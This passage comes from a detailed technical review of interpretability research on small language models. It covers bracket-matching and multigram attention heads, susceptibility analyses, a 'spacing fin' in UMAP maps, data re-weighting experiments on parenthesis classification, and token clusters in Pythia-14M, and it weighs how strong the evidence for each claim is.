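The researchers then ran four clustering algorithms on the heads' coefficients over training, measured on the full mixture and on code. When set to find two groups in layer 1, three of the four separated the induction heads from the other six. For one of those three, the groups learned from the first model also picked out exactly the induction heads in layer 1 of the other three models, which were trained from different seeds. Ablation scores, which measure the rise in average loss when a head is removed, distinguished head 1:6 from the multigram heads less clearly.

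The curves show that the six heads develop alike, but not what they do. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues investigated each head's function using their list of the tokens whose predictions worsened most when they ablated it. They tried to explain each token first as part of an induction pattern, then as a closing bracket, then as part of a skip n-gram from a preset list. They counted a remaining token as part of an n-gram if the same sequence, from the most-attended token to the predicted one, occurred at least twice among the affected tokens.

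| Head | Predictions that ablation harms |
|---|---|
| 1:0 | Numbers, prices, hyphenated phrases, time spans ending in "ago" |
| 1:1 | Proper nouns, text after double spaces, the ends of comparisons |
| 1:2 | Dates and the starts of sentences |
| 1:3 | Paired expressions such as "neither … nor"; abbreviations |
| 1:4 | Phrases from news articles; verb phrases such as "keep … safe" |
| 1:5 | Closing brackets and quotation marks |

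The coefficient also tracks how much each head has memorised. The number of distinct patterns the researchers attributed to a head accounts for 81 per cent of the variation in final coefficients across the heads of layer 1, and 78 per cent in layer 0.

Multigram heads are less uniform than their name suggests, because the label is partly a default for heads left over once the other types are identified. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues also compiled some entries on the list of skip n-grams by reading the tokens that ablation had affected, so the list was bound to fit those tokens fairly well. The ablations still support the broad claim that these heads predict familiar sequences rather than arbitrary repeated ones.

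The six heads also group together in how their susceptibilities change with the length of the preceding text. Baker and colleagues averaged each head's susceptibilities over tokens with the same amount of preceding text. The averages generally rose as that text grew longer, and from about ten tokens onwards they rose fastest in 1:0 to 1:5. This is consistent with these heads suppressing induction patterns, since a longer text contains more pairs that can repeat, but Baker and colleagues say the full explanation is unclear.

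### Three bracket-matching heads

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues call bracket-matching heads "Dyck heads", after the formal languages of correctly matched brackets. An affected token counts as a Dyck pattern if it contains a closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one and everything between the two is correctly nested. The head does not have to attend to the opening bracket.

Their definition of a bracket covers round, square, curly and angle brackets, quotation marks, and the asterisks of Markdown formatting. It also covers verbal pairs such as "either … or", "most … ever", and "why" followed by a question mark.

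They label each head by whichever pattern explains the largest share of its affected tokens, even if that share is well below half. Three heads qualify as Dyck heads:

| Head | Share explained as Dyck patterns | Speciality | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:5 | 98% | Brackets, quotation marks and other symbols | Mostly on the opening symbol |
| 1:3 | 43.2% | Verbal pairs and one kind of quotation mark | Mostly on the opening token |
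| 0:7 | 23.4% | Similar tokens to 1:5 | Spread over many tokens |

The ablation evidence for 1:5 is about as clear as such evidence can be. Head 1:3 is a bracket-matching head only in the broad sense, and skip n-grams explain a further 32.6 per cent of its tokens. The case for 0:7 depends partly on manual inspection, in which Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that their automatic test had missed some of the head's quotation marks and that other tokens were bracket-like, such as text in capitals with several spaces on either side.

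The developmental curves partly agree with this list. When the researchers sorted the layer 1 curves into four groups, three of the four algorithms paired 1:3 with 1:5. The fourth put 1:5 in its own group and 1:3 with 1:1 and 1:2. The first three also paired 1:1 with 1:2 and 1:0 with 1:4, but ablation shows no obvious basis for that division. The researchers chose the number of groups by eye, because the standard measures of clustering quality were unreliable with only eight curves.

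Heads 1:3 and 1:5 could also have similar curves simply because both do something uncomplicated, whether or not they do the same thing. The coefficient measures complexity, and these two have the fewest distinct patterns of the six multigram heads. One clustering result supports this explanation. When set to find two groups, the algorithm failed to isolate the induction heads and put 1:3 and 1:5 in with them. Brackets and repeated sequences have little in common as text, but short rules can describe both.

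### A circuit for nested brackets

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues used the refined coefficient for a more specific part of the bracket evidence, to study when heads in the two layers begin to work together on multigrams. A one-layer transformer can predict simple multigrams but has no later layer to pass information to, so they trained one and used its predictions as the data distribution q′. A head's coefficient on this distribution reflects how much information the head holds about sequences that one layer can predict.

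During stage LM3, this coefficient began to fall in the layer 0 multigram heads while it rose in layer 1. In layer 1 it began to fall too during LM5, but much less. The fall in layer 0 was unexpected because ablation indicated that those heads were mainly involved in multigram prediction throughout training. The researchers suspected that the layer 0 heads were giving up some simple sequences to supply information to the layer 1 heads.

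Head 0:7 fitted this account. At step 8,500, ablating it harmed predictions inside words such as "transient" and "transactions". By the end of training, those words were no longer among the tokens most affected by ablation, which instead harmed predictions of closing brackets. K-composition between the two layers' multigram heads, which had fallen earlier, also began to rise during LM4.

The decisive test used path patching on synthetic sentences with parentheses. Mean-ablating head 1:5 sharply increased the loss on the closing bracket. The researchers then mean-ablated all the layer 0 multigram heads, recorded 1:5's output, and inserted it into an otherwise normal run. This separates the multigram heads' contribution to 1:5 from their other effects.

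When a quotation was nested inside the parentheses, the procedure raised the loss at about the stage of training when the heads were expected to change roles. With plain parentheses, it harmed prediction during LM4 but had little effect by the end of training. Head 1:5 therefore seems to handle simple brackets mostly by itself but to need layer 0 for nested ones.

This is the best evidence in the 3M model that a developmental signal can lead researchers to a mechanism other than induction. The signal suggested that the two layers had begun to work together, and a causal experiment supported this. However, the experiment disabled five layer 0 heads together, so it does not show that 0:7 specifically supplies the information. It also covered only one seed. For the other three seeds, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues identify the previous-token, current-token and induction heads and describe the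 rest only as apparent multigram heads.

### Closing brackets in the third susceptibility component

The evidence from susceptibilities is weaker. In Baker and colleagues' analysis, closing brackets are prominent among the tokens with large negative coefficients on the third principal component, in both layers. Five heads, including all three Dyck heads, have positive loadings on this component. For those heads, the component lowers the susceptibility to closing brackets, which Baker and colleagues interpret as the heads expressing them. This is the expected direction for heads that help close brackets.

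Several things make the match looser than the one for induction:

- Two of the five heads are not Dyck heads. Baker and colleagues say that the role of one of them, 1:4, is unclear. They suggest that some of its patterns, such as the slash that follows "://" in a web address, are brackets in a generalised sense, or that its loading reflects other kinds of token in the component. They do not discuss the fifth head.
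- Their category of closing brackets is much narrower than the definition behind the list of Dyck heads. It leaves out verbal pairs such as "neither … nor", which are the main speciality of 1:3. If the component is about closing brackets in the narrow sense, ablation gives little reason to expect 1:3 in it.
- The tokens with large coefficients differ more between the layers than they do for the first two components.

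Baker and colleagues analysed each layer separately, so each layer has its own third component. The calculation doesn't link head 0:7 in one layer with heads 1:3 and 1:5 in the other; the link is that closing brackets are prominent in both components. The induction result also combines separate analyses of the two layers, but there the signs picked out every head in the circuit and no others.

A split among the multigram heads was also likely regardless of what the heads do, because principal components are perpendicular to one another. In layer 1, the first component is nearly uniform, and the second separates the two induction heads, 1:6 and 1:7, from the other six. If the second component's loadings were equal within each of those groups, the third's would have to sum to zero within each group, so it would have to divide the multigram heads among themselves, or 1:6 from 1:7, or both. The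 only evidence is therefore which heads fall on the positive side, and its strength depends on how easily three Dyck heads could land among those five by chance.

Other analyses add little support. The component is stable across repeated draws of tokens, but that does not show that it concerns brackets. In the analysis of whole training trajectories, no leading component singles out the three Dyck heads. Baker and colleagues make no claim about bracket matching in the other three seeds, and without a list of Dyck heads for those seeds, nobody could check such a claim.

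Baker and colleagues conclude only that the component seems "somewhat related" to the bracket-matching structure that ablation found, and that this relationship is less clear than the one between the second component and induction. That seems right, because someone who had only the susceptibilities might have guessed that five heads had something to do with closing brackets, but would have had no way to tell which three to keep.

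### Two algorithms for checking parentheses

In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet used brackets for a different kind of test, trying to control which of two algorithms transformers learned for classifying strings of parentheses as correct or incorrect. The task came from earlier work by Li and colleagues.

Each string has an even number of parentheses, up to 40, and traces a path that goes up a step at each opening parenthesis and down a step at each closing one. The Nested algorithm accepts a string if the path ends at its starting height and never goes below it. The Equal-Count algorithm checks only that the path ends at its starting height. The training data leave out every string on which the algorithms disagree, so either one can score perfectly.

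| String | Opening, closing | Nested | Equal-Count | In the training distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(()())` | 3, 3 | Accepts | Accepts | Yes |
| `(())))` | 2, 4 | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| `)()())` | 2, 4 | Rejects | Rejects | Yes |
| `))((` | 2, 2 | Rejects | Accepts | No |
| `())(()` | 3, 3 | Rejects | Accepts | No |

Accuracy on the excluded strings shows which algorithm a model has learned. A model that uses Nested should reject nearly all of them and score near 1, while a model that uses Equal-Count should accept them and score near 0.

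The theory behind the intervention says that, among solutions with the same loss, Bayesian inference prefers the one with the lower local learning coefficient. With n training examples, the log odds of Nested against Equal-Count are approximately

(λ_EQ − λ_N) log n.

Raising λ for one algorithm should therefore make the other more likely. This prediction assumes that ordinary training tends to find the solutions that Bayesian inference favours. Wang and Murfet treat that assumption as a hypothesis with some support.

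They computed susceptibilities for the whole model rather than for separate heads, to find strings that would move the two coefficients apart. A positive susceptibility means extra weight on a string raises λ for that solution. When the susceptibilities for the two algorithms have equal overall size, the re-weighting equation simplifies, and favouring Nested means changing each string's weight in proportion to χ_EQ − χ_N, its susceptibility under Equal-Count minus its susceptibility under Nested.

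### Choosing the strings and retraining

Wang and Murfet measured 1,024 training strings in 30 existing models. They then averaged the results over the three models with the highest accuracy on the excluded strings (0.911 to 0.915) and over the three with the lowest (0.000 to 0.111). Two types of string stood out:

- "Almost nested" strings would be correct but for two extra closing parentheses at the end, as in `(())))`. They had relatively high susceptibilities in the Nested models.
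- "Almost equal" strings have two more parentheses of one kind than of the other, and their paths tend to spend more time below the starting height than above it, as in `)()())`. They had relatively high susceptibilities in the Equal-Count models.

The second choice depended partly on human judgement. The most extreme strings in that direction were correct ones, but Wang and Murfet could not see a clear pattern in them, so they used the incorrect strings, which were nearly as extreme.

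They generated more strings of each type and used them to replace randomly chosen incorrect strings in the original 200,000 training examples. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Incorrect strings removed | Strings added | Predicted shift | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | None | None | 0.310 |
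| Almost Nested | 36,600 | 18,300, two copies each | Towards Equal-Count | 0.004 |
| Almost Equal | 67,100 | 19,000, four copies each | Towards Nested | 0.497 |

All 100 models trained on the Almost Nested data learned Equal-Count. If each model followed one algorithm perfectly, the means would equal the proportions that learned Nested, which would have fallen from 31 per cent to almost none in one case and risen to about half in the other. But even the best of the 30 original models rejected only about 91 per cent of the excluded strings, so the means are only a guide to the proportions.

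In one respect this is a better test than the induction experiment, whose outcome was easy to predict without susceptibilities. It is much less obvious that showing a model more strings that are almost correctly nested would stop it from learning to check nesting. One could at least as naturally guess that it would help, so the susceptibilities appear to have provided new information. Replacing ordinary incorrect strings with near misses cannot by itself explain the outcome, because both interventions did that and their results moved in opposite directions.

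The predicted mechanism held in only one case. Wang and Murfet measured λ on each dataset in 15 of the original models. The Almost Nested data raised it substantially in Nested models and hardly at all in Equal-Count models, as intended. The Almost Equal data should have raised it in Equal-Count models, but λ fell in all the models, and furthest in the Nested ones. This still moved the gap between the algorithms in the right direction, but by making Nested simpler rather than Equal-Count more complex. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for an equation that describes very small changes.

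### From parenthesis strings to brackets in text

The parenthesis experiment shows that susceptibilities can carry useful information about a mechanism other than induction, but not that they can be used to discover an unknown one. Wang and Murfet already knew both algorithms, had models that behaved like each, and could use the excluded strings to tell which was which. For the third component in the 3M model, by contrast, researchers have a pattern in the susceptibilities and want to discover the mechanism behind it. Whole-model susceptibilities also don't show which heads implement a mechanism, whereas the claim about Dyck heads is about particular heads.

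Ordinary text also poses a different problem, because a language model has to predict when a bracket will close and which kind it will be, whereas the classifier judges a complete string with only one kind. A running count is enough for one kind, but with several the model must also remember the order in which they opened. Every string that separates Nested from Equal-Count has a bracket that closes when none is open, which is presumably uncommon in prose outside lists and typing errors.

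The 3M model may use neither algorithm. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues classify Dyck patterns as a special case of skip n-grams, and head 1:5 attends mainly to the opening symbol that matches the closing symbol it helps predict. A head could do much of this by learning that each opening symbol makes a particular closing symbol more likely later, without checking the whole sequence. The path-patching result suggests that something more happens when brackets are nested, but the researchers did not work out what the layer 0 heads contribute.

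A closer counterpart to the induction experiment would re-weight natural text along the third component and test whether bracket matching in head 1:5 develops earlier or later while other abilities stay the same. Wang and Murfet re-weighted language data only along the second component.

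## Spacing tokens, a grouping with no known circuit

Researchers had ablation results to compare with the susceptibilities for induction and brackets, but nothing comparable for spacing tokens. Wang, Baker and colleagues claim that the 3M model has a structure for counting spaces because they noticed an unfamiliar shape in a map of the susceptibilities and inferred that something in the model had produced it.

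They say they investigated the map's other large changes because the induction circuit was visible in it. The most obvious of these changes was the movement of spacing tokens. The main text suggests that the model develops some structure, possibly spread across many heads, for telling spacing tokens apart and counting them. The abstract is more definite, describing a structure "dedicated to counting space tokens".

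### How UMAP draws the map

Plotting each token's 16 susceptibilities exactly would need 16 axes. The UMAP algorithm compresses such data into two or three dimensions. It finds each point's nearest neighbours in the original space, then arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together. Wang, Baker and colleagues applied it to 260,000 tokens, using 45 neighbours for each, and published two-dimensional views of the resulting three-dimensional arrangement. The tokens form a long, thin body, with the first principal component running along its length and the second across it.

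Compressing data this much always distorts it. UMAP does not preserve the large-scale layout, so the gap between two groups is a poor guide to how different they are. It also spreads points out fairly evenly, even where the original data vary in density. If the number of neighbours is set too low, it can produce clusters that are not in the original data.

To address these problems, Wang, Baker and colleagues redrew the map with the number of neighbours ranging from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000, and dismissed any pattern that did not appear in every version. They also varied how tightly the algorithm could pack neighbouring points, which made little difference. Gordon and colleagues, several of whom worked on this study, later studied Pythia-14M. They call UMAP "purely illustrative" and find their token groups in the original susceptibilities instead.

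### The spacing fin

About 42,000 of the sampled tokens are spacing tokens. At the end of training, some of them form what Wang, Baker and colleagues call the spacing fin, a flap sticking out of the body of the map. A typical token in the fin is a space that follows a run of other spaces. Tokens further from the body tend to follow longer runs, and some at the rim follow hundreds of spaces.

The fin took shape in stages in seed 1, the model they studied most closely:

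| Training step | Position of the spacing tokens |
|---|---|
| 900 | Spread along the whole body |
| 9,000 | Tokens that follow runs of spaces form a separate cluster |
| 17,500 | The cluster has rejoined the body beside ordinary single spaces |
| 49,900 | It has also joined the body beside the newlines, completing the fin |

The cluster at step 9,000 stayed separate when the researchers raised the number of neighbours from 45 to 125. The average susceptibility to spacing tokens had already begun to fall in both layers at around step 1,000.

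The first join is easy to understand, because a space that follows one or two others is similar to an ordinary space. The second is less obvious. *Patterning* explains that this side of the fin consists of runs of spaces ending in a newline, and that these runs also get shorter towards the body.

### Evidence outside the map

Wang, Baker and colleagues also ran a check that does not depend on UMAP. For each head, they averaged the susceptibilities of all spacing tokens with at least a certain number of spacing tokens before them, and raised that minimum from 1 to 80. The averages shift as the minimum rises, so the length of the run affects the original susceptibilities.

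This does not show that the model counts spaces. The groups being averaged overlap, since a token that follows 40 spaces is also in the group that follows at least 20. If the heads only distinguished runs shorter than ten from longer ones, the average would still change gradually as the minimum rose from one to ten, because the share of long runs in the group would grow.

A second check went less well, because the fin is not visible in a plot of the first three principal components, which account for 98.39 per cent of the variance. Its tokens appear there as a dense cluster inside the body. Wang, Baker and colleagues conclude that the information separating the fin must lie in the remaining components, which together hold only 1.61 per cent of the variance. This small share does not rule out the fin, since long runs of spaces are uncommon and the induction component is small too. But UMAP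 may exaggerate the fin's size, because it tends to spread a dense cluster over a wider area.

In the induction case, researchers validated a principal component whose loadings picked out the right heads, and they could then trace the thickening of the map during training to that component. For the fin, they have a shape in the map and a shift in some averages, but no component they can match to a set of heads. The success on induction therefore supports the underlying susceptibilities more than it supports this way of interpreting them.

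All four models end up with a spacing fin, but only seeds 1 and 2 show a cluster of spacing tokens leaving the body beforehand. Wang, Baker and colleagues did not investigate why seeds 3 and 4 differ. They compared all four at the same few checkpoints, so they could have missed a brief separation. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) observes that the susceptibility framework does not address whether a response is reproducible. Here the models reproduce the final arrangement, at least by eye, without reproducing the path to it. All four also learned from the same kind of text through the same tokenizer, so a property of the text could explain why the fin recurs.

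### No circuit and no test of counting

Wang, Baker and colleagues say they lack a complete mechanistic explanation of the fin, and that it is "not obviously encoded by a small subset of heads". They propose the fin as a target for mechanistic analysis, but report no ablation or patching experiments on spacing tokens. In earlier ablations, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues found that head 1:1 helps to predict text after double spaces, but this is a weak lead because it may have nothing to do with the length of a run.

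A diffuse mechanism is quite possible, and ablating any one head might then have almost no effect. But this makes the claim that a mechanism exists hard to refute, because failing to find responsible heads could equally be taken as evidence that the mechanism is diffuse. Researchers would need to ablate or patch groups of heads and show that this harms predictions inside runs of spaces more than other predictions.

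The claim that the model counts spaces needs separate evidence. Programmers often indent code in multiples of four spaces, so a model that tracked the length of a run could predict where the spaces will stop. A model that registered only that most recent tokens were spaces might produce a similar fin without being able to tell seven spaces from eight. The two models would predict the next token differently, but Wang, Baker and colleagues do not report testing for this difference.

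### Simpler explanations

Several simpler explanations could account for some or all of the fin. The published data rule out only one, the frequency of the space token itself.

Overall token frequency cannot explain the separation between the fin and the body of the map, because the same token, a single space, appears both in the body and at the rim of the fin. This holds even though spacing tokens are the most common category in some of the datasets, including computer code. The frequency of the context might still matter. The number of spacing tokens falls roughly exponentially as the run before them gets longer, so a map ordered by run length is also ordered by rarity.

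The 3M model's vocabulary of 5,000 tokens often leaves spaces as separate tokens, and Wang, Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes the fin more prominent. Pythia's tokenizer can represent up to 24 consecutive spaces as one token, but Gordon and colleagues still find that spacing tokens separate from other tokens in Pythia models with 14 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The small tokenizer is therefore unlikely to be the only reason spacing tokens stand apart. This result does not replicate the fin, which is an ordering of spacing tokens by how many spacing tokens precede them. When one token can represent a whole run of spaces, the length of the run depends partly on which token is used.

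A long run of spaces is the simplest possible repeated sequence. An induction head that attended to the token after an earlier space would usually find another space. The researchers' definition of an induction pattern explicitly excludes spaces and newlines, as well as common pairs, which two spaces in a row almost certainly are. The fin might therefore partly reflect the induction circuit acting on tokens that the researchers had labelled differently. The timing counts against this explanation for the first separation, because the cluster was already visible at step 9,000, when the induction heads had only begun to form. The circuit could still have contributed to later changes, and the model could have used a simpler rule, that a space tends to follow a space, from early in training.

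**Low loss.** After fifty spaces, another space is usually a safe prediction. Suppose a model is so certain of the next token that its loss stays at zero in every sampled weight setting. Then ℓ_xy − L is simply −L, and the susceptibility becomes

χ = −Cov[φ_C, −L] = Cov[φ_C, L].

The right-hand side does not depend on the token, so all perfectly predictable tokens would have the same 16 susceptibilities and land on the same point. As a run of spaces grew longer and the next space became more certain, its tokens would approach that point, producing a dense cluster ordered by run length. Wang, Baker and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the plot of principal components.

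Baker and colleagues found very little correlation between per-token susceptibilities and per-token losses, but this does not rule out low loss as the explanation. The correlation covers tokens of all kinds, and could be close to zero even if the most predictable ones converged. The side of the fin where runs end in newlines is better evidence against low loss as a full explanation, since the end of a run should be harder to predict than its continuation. A direct test would be to check where other highly predictable tokens fall. If they lie far from the fin, low loss cannot be what groups the tokens in it.

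A token that follows 200 spaces is at least the 201st token in its text. Susceptibilities generally rise with the amount of preceding text, especially in some layer 1 heads, so the averages for long runs of spaces mix the effect of the spaces with the effect of position. Comparing tokens at the same position after runs of different lengths would separate the two effects.

### Removing the fin and growing another

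In an appendix to *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet report two experiments in which they changed the training text and retrained the model. They chose both changes by inspecting the map, without using the re-weighting equation.

The first was meant to stunt the spacing fin. Wang and Murfet replaced every run of spaces with one space, and every run of spaces followed by newlines with a single newline. They left tabs and a few rarer spacing characters alone. The second was meant to grow a similar fin for delimiters. Each closing curly bracket had a 50 per cent chance of becoming a run of 1 to 50 brackets, with every length equally likely. On average, each original bracket became about 13.

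| | Spacing experiment | Delimiter experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Text used to measure susceptibilities | Original | Edited, with the extra brackets |
| Change in the map | Former fin tokens move towards one end of the body and smear out | A new fin appears, ordered by the number of preceding delimiters |
| Loss on the original text | Slightly higher than the original model's | Almost the same as the original model's |
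| Other token categories affected | Mainly numbers | Mainly numbers |

Both results went in the expected direction. The delimiter result is more impressive because Wang and Murfet predicted a shape that had not existed before. But they judged both results by eye and report no measure of the size of either effect, such as how accurately a token's position in the map predicts the length of the run before it. They also describe only one retrained model for each experiment. Two of the four original seeds lacked the early separation, so retrained models might well vary too.

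The model trained without runs of spaces had slightly higher loss than the original model on the original text, but almost exactly matched it on text with the runs removed. The damage therefore seems largely confined to runs of spaces, and the change in the map is not due to the model being worse in general. The average susceptibilities were also fairly stable for most categories, although those for numbers changed noticeably in both experiments.

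The delimiter experiment lacks an important comparison, because Wang and Murfet do not report what happens when the original model reads the text with extra brackets. They measured the new model on the edited text, so both the model and the text differed from the original. If the original model also showed a delimiter fin on the edited text, training on the brackets would not have been necessary to produce it. This is a realistic possibility because the original model could already continue repeated sequences to some extent.

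The result also makes repetition a more plausible explanation of the spacing fin. If long runs of curly brackets produce the same shape as long runs of spaces, the model may have a general response to repeated tokens rather than a structure dedicated to spaces. Training on long runs of an arbitrary letter would help show how general the response is.

### A mechanism in the model or a pattern in the data

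The spacing experiment comes closer to separating the model's effect from the data's. Wang and Murfet measured the original and retrained models on the same text, so the difference between the maps must come from what the models had learned. This rules out the most sceptical reading, that the fin is purely a property of the text.

This result is still far from identifying a mechanism. A model trained without long runs of spaces predicts them less well, as the loss measurements confirm. Susceptibilities depend on how losses respond to changes in the weights, so we would expect them to change too, whether the original model had a dedicated counter, had a general response to repetition, or simply assigned a high probability to another space.

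Gordon and colleagues' decomposition of susceptibilities also suggests how an orderly fin could arise without a mechanism that counts spaces. The text that follows 30 spaces is presumably much like the text that follows 31. If so, the two cases have similar profiles in the data, and any model will tend to place them close together. The fin can appear only if the model responds to something about runs of spaces, but its smooth ordering may come from the text.

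Susceptibilities can still carry information about how a system works, as well as what it does. *Interpretability for Turing Machines* (Snikkers, Salazar and colleagues, 2026) studied finite automata, simple machines that read a string one symbol at a time and move between a fixed set of states. It mapped the susceptibilities of 38,019 automata that all gave the same answers on a set of test strings. Those that sent accepted and rejected strings through entirely separate states formed their own large cluster, which differences in answers to the test strings cannot explain. Snikkers and colleagues could check what the cluster meant because they knew the full design of every machine, and no comparable knowledge exists for the spacing fin.

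Judging the outcome with something other than susceptibilities can also strengthen such a claim. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate grids in which a connected path of occupied cells runs from bottom to top. They examined the susceptibilities for the cells that had to be occupied for such a path to exist, and predicted from them that sparser grids would make the task easier to learn. They then retrained the model on sparser or denser grids and measured how far up the grid its connected clusters reached. As predicted, the models trained on sparser grids learned faster.

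That measurement could have contradicted the prediction whatever the susceptibilities looked like. The main outcome of the fin experiments, by contrast, was another map of susceptibilities. Their only outside measurement was the loss, and it was predictable without a map that a model trained without runs of spaces would be worse at predicting them. Even the grid experiment would not settle the question about spaces, because Hitchcock and colleagues measured how the whole model's loss responded and did not try to find which components were responsible.

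## Formatting and delimiter clusters in Pythia-14M

Wang, Baker and colleagues found the spacing fin by looking at a map. Gordon and colleagues instead applied an algorithm to Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens, many of them made up of brackets, quotation marks, markup or indentation. Readers can usually recognise what the tokens in a cluster have in common, and another descriptive method detects some of the same patterns. But showing that particular parts of the model produce the predictions in a cluster would require an experiment such as ablation.

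### From susceptibilities to a graph

Gordon and colleagues sampled 60,000 tokens in context from each of 13 parts of the Pile, or 780,000 in total. The parts include computer code, court opinions, emails from the energy company Enron, and computer-generated mathematics problems. Each token has 32 susceptibilities, one for each model component they measured.

They put the components on a common scale and subtracted each token's average across the 32 components. This removes most of the response all components share, which would otherwise dominate the distances between tokens. Two tokens are then close if the same components respond to both more strongly, or less strongly, than the rest.

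The next step was to connect each token to its 45 nearest neighbours. The weight of the connection between tokens x and y is

w(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / σ_x σ_y),

where ‖x − y‖ is the distance between them and σ_x is the distance from x to its 45th neighbour. Close pairs have heavier connections, and the σ terms adjust for how crowded each region is.

A good cluster in such a graph has heavy connections inside it and light ones leading out. Conductance measures this. For a set S of tokens,

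conductance(S) = (weight of the connections leaving S) / (total degree of S),

where a token's degree is the total weight of its connections. If S has a larger total degree than the tokens outside it, the denominator is the total degree of those outside. Conductance runs from 0, for a set with no outside connections, to 1, for a set with no inside connections.

For example, suppose a graph has six tokens. A, B and C are all connected to one another with weight 1, and so are D, E and F. One weaker connection, of weight 0.5, joins C to D. Starting from A and adding one token at a time gives these values:

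| Set | Weight leaving | Denominator | Conductance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |
| A, B | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.08 |
| A, B, C, D | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| A, B, C, D, E | 2 | 2 | 1.00 |

The minimum correctly picks out A, B and C. The real algorithm works similarly. It chooses a token at random and ranks the others by how often a random walk visits them when the walk keeps jumping back to the chosen token. It then adds tokens in that order and keeps the set with the lowest conductance. If that set contains more than 99 per cent of the ranked tokens, the algorithm discards it as part of the undivided main body. It also discards sets of fewer than 20 tokens. It repeats the search from new starting points until it has dealt with all but 0.1 per cent of the tokens.

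The count of 510 clusters depends partly on these settings. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that other choices could move the boundaries between clusters, though they found the results robust to reasonable changes. Three of the clusters also share the same pattern, opening parentheses after function names in mathematics problems, and have almost identical labels.

### Why similar tokens should respond alike

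In theory, tokens form a cluster because they draw in similar proportions on the modes of the data, the patterns that link contexts to continuations. Gordon and colleagues illustrate this with a toy example about what follows a full stop. One context always continues with a capitalised word, a second always continues with a newline, and a third can continue either way. When the third is equally likely to go either way, the two modes have these weights, up to scale:

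| | Shared mode | Contrast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Context that leads to a capital | 1 | 1 |
| Context that leads to a newline | 1 | −1 |
| Ambiguous context | 1 | 0 |
| Continuation: capitalised word | 1 | 1 |
| Continuation: newline | 1 | −1 |

The contrast mode captures the choice between a capital and a newline. The ambiguous context has no weight on this mode, because that context doesn't help predict which will come.

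A token's score on a pair of modes is the context's weight on one mode times the continuation's weight on the other, and it measures how strongly the token in that context draws on the pair. When the contrast mode is paired with itself, a capital after the first context scores 1 × 1 = 1, and a newline after the second scores (−1) × (−1) = 1. The two cases also score the same when the shared mode is paired with itself. Their scores differ only when the pair contains two different modes. For example, the context's shared weight times the continuation's contrast weight is 1 for the capital and −1 for the newline.

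This complicates the simplest account of a cluster, in which its tokens share one dominant mode and the model responds strongly to that mode. On that account, capitals and newlines in the toy example would fall on the same point. In Pythia-14M they fall into separate clusters, so if the toy example is representative, the model's responses to mixed pairs of modes must also matter. The general theory allows for this, and real text has many more modes that could help separate capitals from newlines.

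Nobody can calculate the modes of real text, because that would require knowing the true probability of every continuation in every context. Gordon and colleagues therefore present the link between an actual cluster and a mode as a hypothesis. The theory also doesn't predict whether the response to a mode is localized in a few components or spread over many.

### The same token in different roles

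If clusters merely sorted tokens by identity, every opening parenthesis would be in one place. Several common marks are divided by their use instead:

| Token | Use | Clusters |
|---|---|---|
| `(` | After a function name, as in f(x) | C81, C95, C349 |
| `(` | Before a multiple-choice option, as in (a) | C241, C316 |
| `"` | Opening a quotation | C168, C174 |
| `"` and forms such as `."` | Closing a quotation | C69, C182, C372, C469 |
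| `"` | In code and HTML | C385 |
| `*` | Multiplication | C15, C57 |
| `*` | Marking italics | C504 |

Conversely, one cluster can contain different tokens. C182 contains several tokens that close a quotation, including some that combine the quotation mark with a comma or a full stop. C58 contains the letters h, u, y, o and w when they are variables after a multiplication sign.

The parentheses are a better example than the asterisks because both uses of the parenthesis appear in the mathematics problems. The asterisks that mark italics come mostly from scientific writing, and those that mark multiplication come largely from mathematics problems, so the type of document could account for the difference.

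Even so, a model may be able to tell these two uses apart by looking back a single token. In the first, the token before the parenthesis is the name of a function, and in the second it is usually a double space. The quotation marks are harder to explain this way, though a nearby space or punctuation mark would often be enough.

Gordon and colleagues say that the two uses of the parenthesis seem to involve different computational mechanisms. The clusters support a weaker claim, that some components respond differently to the two uses, relative to the other components. This could happen if one head helps with both uses but matters more for one, or if several heads each respond slightly differently without specialising in either.

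In the 3M model, each head had a loading on the induction component, and those loadings could be compared with a list of known heads. The published list of the 510 clusters includes each cluster's label, category and any matching autoencoder feature, but not its components. Those could be worked out from the original data, which has a value for each token on each of the 32 components. Comparing the average values for C81 and C241 would show which components separate the two clusters, and so which ones to ablate.

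Low loss may affect where tokens lie in Pythia-14M's clusters, but it cannot be the only factor. The model has separate clusters for "States" after "United", "://" after "http", and "enron" after the @ sign in an email address, although all of these should be easy to predict. If low loss alone determined their position, they would lie in one place.

### The chain of HTML clusters

The most elaborate delimiter example follows the order of an HTML tag. A link might begin with `<a href="page.html">` and end with `</a>`. Gordon and colleagues find clusters for each step:

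| Part of the markup | Clusters |
|---|---|
| `<` | C18, C151, C242, C506 |
| Tag name, such as `a` or `div` | C149, C377, C426 |
| Attribute, such as `class` or `href` | C330, C197 |
| `="` | C251 |
| `>` or a compound form, ending the opening tag | C52, C56, C170 |
| `</` | C190, C266 |
| Name inside the closing tag | C217 |
| `>`, ending the closing tag | C52, C170, C244 |

They call such a chain a network and suggest that linked patterns in the data produce interacting structure in the model. However, they define the links by the text, where one cluster leads to another if tokens from the first often appear in the contexts of the second. HTML guarantees many of these links, because an attribute has to come after a tag name. To show that the model's parts interact, researchers would need to change one component's output and observe the effect on another, as Wang, Hoogland and colleagues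 did with path patching for nested brackets.

The separation by role is also incomplete. C52 and C170 appear twice in the chain because they contain angle brackets that end opening tags and others that end closing tags. C426 mixes names from both kinds of tag. C217 is perhaps the most promising for a mechanistic study, since predicting the name in a closing tag usually requires finding the tag that is still open.

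### How easily readers can interpret the clusters

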